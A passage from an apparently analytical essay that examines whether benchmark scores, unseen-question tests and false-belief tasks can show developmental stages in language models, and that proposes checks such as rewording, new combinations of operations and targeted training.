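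A common factor makes it easier to predict a model's results on some benchmarks from its results on others. But factor analysis compares different models, while a claim about stages concerns how a single model is organised. To connect the factor to a stage, researchers would have to change something in one model and see which scores change together.

### Unseen questions that are barely new

Researchers usually guard against memorisation by testing a model on questions it did not train on. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) explain in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that the score on such a test estimates how the model would do on further questions from the same population, provided the test questions are independent samples from that population and there are enough of them. Any broader conclusion needs extra assumptions, which researchers should state and support.

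Stage tests may not meet even these basic conditions. CogLM uses questions written to fit Piaget's descriptions, and nobody has defined a population of formal operational problems to sample from.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, tested how much protection unseen questions give. Benchmarks often come in two parts, a training split for developers to train on and a test split for the final score. The researchers used GRPO to train some copies of a model on the training split and others directly on the test split, then scored all of them on the test split. They measured the gap as

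(score after training on the test split − score after training on the training split) / score after training on the test split.

These are the results for Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, in percent. HeadQA consists of healthcare questions, and DeepScaler is a set of problems compiled from public sources.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training on the training split | After training on the test split |
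|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MATH | 68.8 | 74.0 | 74.0 |
| GSM8K | 88.4 | 91.7 | 91.9 |
| DeepScaler | 35.7 | 42.4 | 42.6 |
| HeadQA | 52.2 | 75.2 | 75.6 |

Training on the exact test questions gave almost no advantage, never much above 1 percent across all four benchmarks and two model sizes. Chen and colleagues also found small gaps with another algorithm, another model family and several other benchmarks.

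With supervised fine-tuning, the gap was between 5 and 36 percent, but this contrast is hard to interpret because fine-tuning often made the models worse. On MATH, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 64.2 percent after fine-tuning on the test questions, lower than before fine-tuning. On HeadQA, the reported scores after fine-tuning on the test split are identical to those before it, which may be a mistake.

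Chen and colleagues conclude that the two splits are so alike that "unseen" no longer means much. Another explanation is that reinforcement learning taught the models little that was specific to any question. The reward depends only on whether an answer was right, so it may mostly reinforce general habits, such as finishing a calculation or using the expected format. The results on MATH fit this explanation, because training on a tenth of the training split already brought the model to 73.6 percent. The HeadQA results fit too, because before training the model scored lower than one half its size, perhaps because the larger model had trouble with the format.

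On either explanation, a good score on unseen questions from a familiar benchmark does not show that a model can handle new kinds of problem. This supports the inventory argument's claim about training, because a model can practise the skills a question requires without seeing the question itself.

Chen and colleagues then applied a stricter standard for what counts as a new question. They trained models on 2,000 similar problems and tested them on five groups of 80 problems, ordered by how much their wording and content differed from the training problems. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 7.25 percentage points on the most similar group and 1.25 on the second least similar. It lost 2.5 points on the least similar group, but that is only two problems out of 80, so the loss is less well established than the decline in gains.

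In another test, Chen and colleagues changed a rule of mathematics. For example, a problem might state that addition comes before multiplication, so that 2 + 3 × 4 equals 20 instead of 14. Accuracy fell from 74.8 percent on ordinary problems to 41.2 percent on altered ones. This drop shows that much of the model's success depended on the familiar rules. Chen and colleagues take it as definitive evidence that the model recites what it has memorised, which is too strong because the model applied the new rule in two-fifths of cases. They also report no scores for people, who might slip back into the usual rule too.

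### Following false beliefs through training

If a test measures what its name suggests, a model that passes it should also have the simpler abilities the test requires. Two studies from 2026 checked this for the false belief task, which psychologists use to test whether children understand that other people can believe something false.

In one of the stories, David puts some wine in the garage and goes out, and Marta moves it to the fridge while he is away. David comes back, and the model has to complete "David thinks the wine is in the". The right answer is the garage, because David falsely believes the wine is still there. In another version, David watches Marta move the wine, so the right answer is the fridge. Other versions replace the last sentence with "David goes to get the wine from the". People answer the false belief questions correctly 83 percent of the time.

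Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested 17 open models. The table below rearranges their results for two sizes of OLMo 2 at the end of pretraining to show how often each model chose the object's original location.

| Model and wording | Chose the original location when the character missed the move (right) | Chose it when the character saw the move (wrong) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 13B, "thinks" | 94% | 81% |
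| 13B, "goes to get" | 54% | 10% |
| 32B, "thinks" | 98% | 65% |
| 32B, "goes to get" | 83% | 25% |

What David saw changes the 13-billion-parameter model's choice by 13 percentage points with the word "thinks" and by 44 points with "goes to get", yet the model scores higher on false beliefs with "thinks". A test with only false beliefs and that word would give it 94 percent, seemingly better than people, and would not show that the model gives nearly the same answer when David has seen everything.

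Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that people often say "thinks" when a belief may be wrong, so the model has learned to expect a mismatch. To test this, they took an instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and subtracted its internal activity on the "goes to get" versions from its activity on the "thinks" versions. Adding the resulting vector to the model's activity on "goes to get" questions improved accuracy on false beliefs and reduced it on true ones, much as the word "thinks" does. This is good causal evidence about the effect of the wording.

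In every row of the table, the models chose the original location more often when David had missed the move, so the result doesn't show that they have no grasp of beliefs. The word "thinks" also affects people in similar ways, though much less strongly. Post-training for reasoning raised overall accuracy but made the ability less reliable, because the models became more sensitive to the wording.

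In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (June 2026), Rivière, Jones and Trott tracked performance on the same task across checkpoints of OLMo 2 and Pythia. Pythia models of all sizes and the smallest OLMo 2 model stayed around chance. Only the OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters improved, and they did so late in pretraining. Rivière and colleagues conclude that a model needs both size and a lot of training text to improve at the task. The two families also differ in other ways, including their data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the amount of text.

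They then tested abilities the task seems to require. They asked where the object was at the start and end of the story, who put it in its original location, and who moved it. If a model could predict where David would look before it could keep track of the wine, its false belief score would probably reflect a shortcut.

The order was partly reassuring for the 13-billion-parameter model, which learned to report both locations and who had moved the object before it improved on questions about false beliefs. By Brainerd's argument, this order isn't evidence of a stage, because understanding a belief about the wine's location already involves keeping track of the wine. But violations of the order are informative for the same reason, and Rivière and colleagues found two.

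The model never became good at saying who first put the object in place. It tended to name the person who moved it later, even though it could often predict where the first person would look. It also failed on the beliefs of the person who moved the object. Marta moved the wine, so she must know where it is, yet after "Marta thinks the wine is in the" the model favoured the garage. It was more likely to choose the garage when David had missed the move, although whether David saw it doesn't affect what Marta knows.

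The timing supports the same conclusion. Late in pretraining, accuracy suddenly rose on false beliefs with "goes to get" and, at the same time, suddenly fell on true beliefs with "thinks". A growing preference for the original location would explain both changes, though the rise alone could be mistaken for the model beginning to understand other minds. This preference can't fully explain the results, because at the end of pretraining the model still usually chose the new location when David had seen the move and the sentence said "goes to get".

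Rivière and colleagues think the model may have a collection of overlapping sensitivities rather than a unified ability to reason about minds. Their evidence comes from one set of 12 basic stories, so other versions of the task might give different results. Still, the method could help with any stage test that has a list of prerequisites. It requires only a model with public checkpoints.

### Two models with the same score

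Suppose researchers write a stage test using ten operations, such as reversing an order or ruling out an option. Each question requires two different operations and has four possible answers. The test uses 15 of the 45 possible pairs, chosen so that every operation appears. Suppose too that models A and B both score 90 percent, which puts both at the test's highest stage.

The researchers then write 200 questions using the other 30 pairs. The operations are the same, and each question still takes two of them.

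| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original test | 90% | 90% |
| New combinations | 85% | 40% |
| Original test, corrected for guessing | 87% | 87% |
| New combinations, corrected for guessing | 80% | 20% |

The correction, which CogLM also uses, matters because a model that guesses would get 25 percent. If each model applied both operations correctly most of the time, its corrected score should stay near 87 percent on the new pairs. With 200 questions, the margin of error on model A's 85 percent is about five points, so chance might explain its drop but can't explain model B's.

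Model B may have learned the 15 original pairs as 15 separate routines. Before concluding this, the researchers should check that the new questions aren't just harder to read. They could test the model on questions written in the same style that need only one operation. If model B gets 95 percent of those right, reading isn't the problem, so it must struggle to combine the operations.

If model A didn't practise the new pairs in training, it has a capability, at least for these ten operations, and we can reasonably expect it to do well on untested pairs. But its scores don't show that it went through a reorganisation, because it could have learned the ten operations one at a time and later learned to combine them. The original test gave both models the same stage, even though only model A could combine the operations freely.

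### Checks for a claim about stages

The weaknesses of these tests suggest four checks, each of which separates a general organisation from a list of skills.

| Check | Expected if one organisation explains the scores | Expected if separate skills explain them |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the questions | Little change | Large drops with unfamiliar wording |
| Use new combinations of the same operations | Accuracy close to what the single operations predict | Accuracy far below it |
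| Train on one type of question | Other types from the same stage also improve | Only that type and close relatives improve |
| Disable the internal structure | All types from that stage get worse | Different types depend on different structures |

A reworded question must keep the same right answer but change the cues that might reveal it. A test also needs matching questions with the opposite answer, as the false belief studies show. Without the stories in which David sees the move, a model that always chose the original location would seem to understand what David believes.

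Tests on new combinations of learned skills provide the best evidence of a capability, but a model can fail them because the problems are longer, or pass them because the combinations appeared in its training data. Researchers can reduce both risks by keeping the number of operations fixed and inventing operations with meaningless names, as Yuan and colleagues did with string functions.

Training a model on only one type of question, such as questions about hidden objects, comes closest to testing the stage itself. If the model's answers on other tasks from that stage also improve, those tasks probably share something. Researchers would also need to train a second copy of the model on equally many questions in the same format that don't involve the ability. If both copies improve equally on the other tasks, the model has only learned how to take the test. If the other tasks don't improve,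 the result is harder to interpret, because a model that already has the organisation may have little left to gain.

A model with a large set of skills that combine freely could also pass the first three checks, so a claim about stages needs internal evidence too. Disabling the structure behind a stage should make the model fail that stage's tasks but still manage simpler ones. The vector for "thinks" shows that this kind of intervention is possible, although it explained only why a model's answers changed with the wording, not how the model reasons about beliefs.
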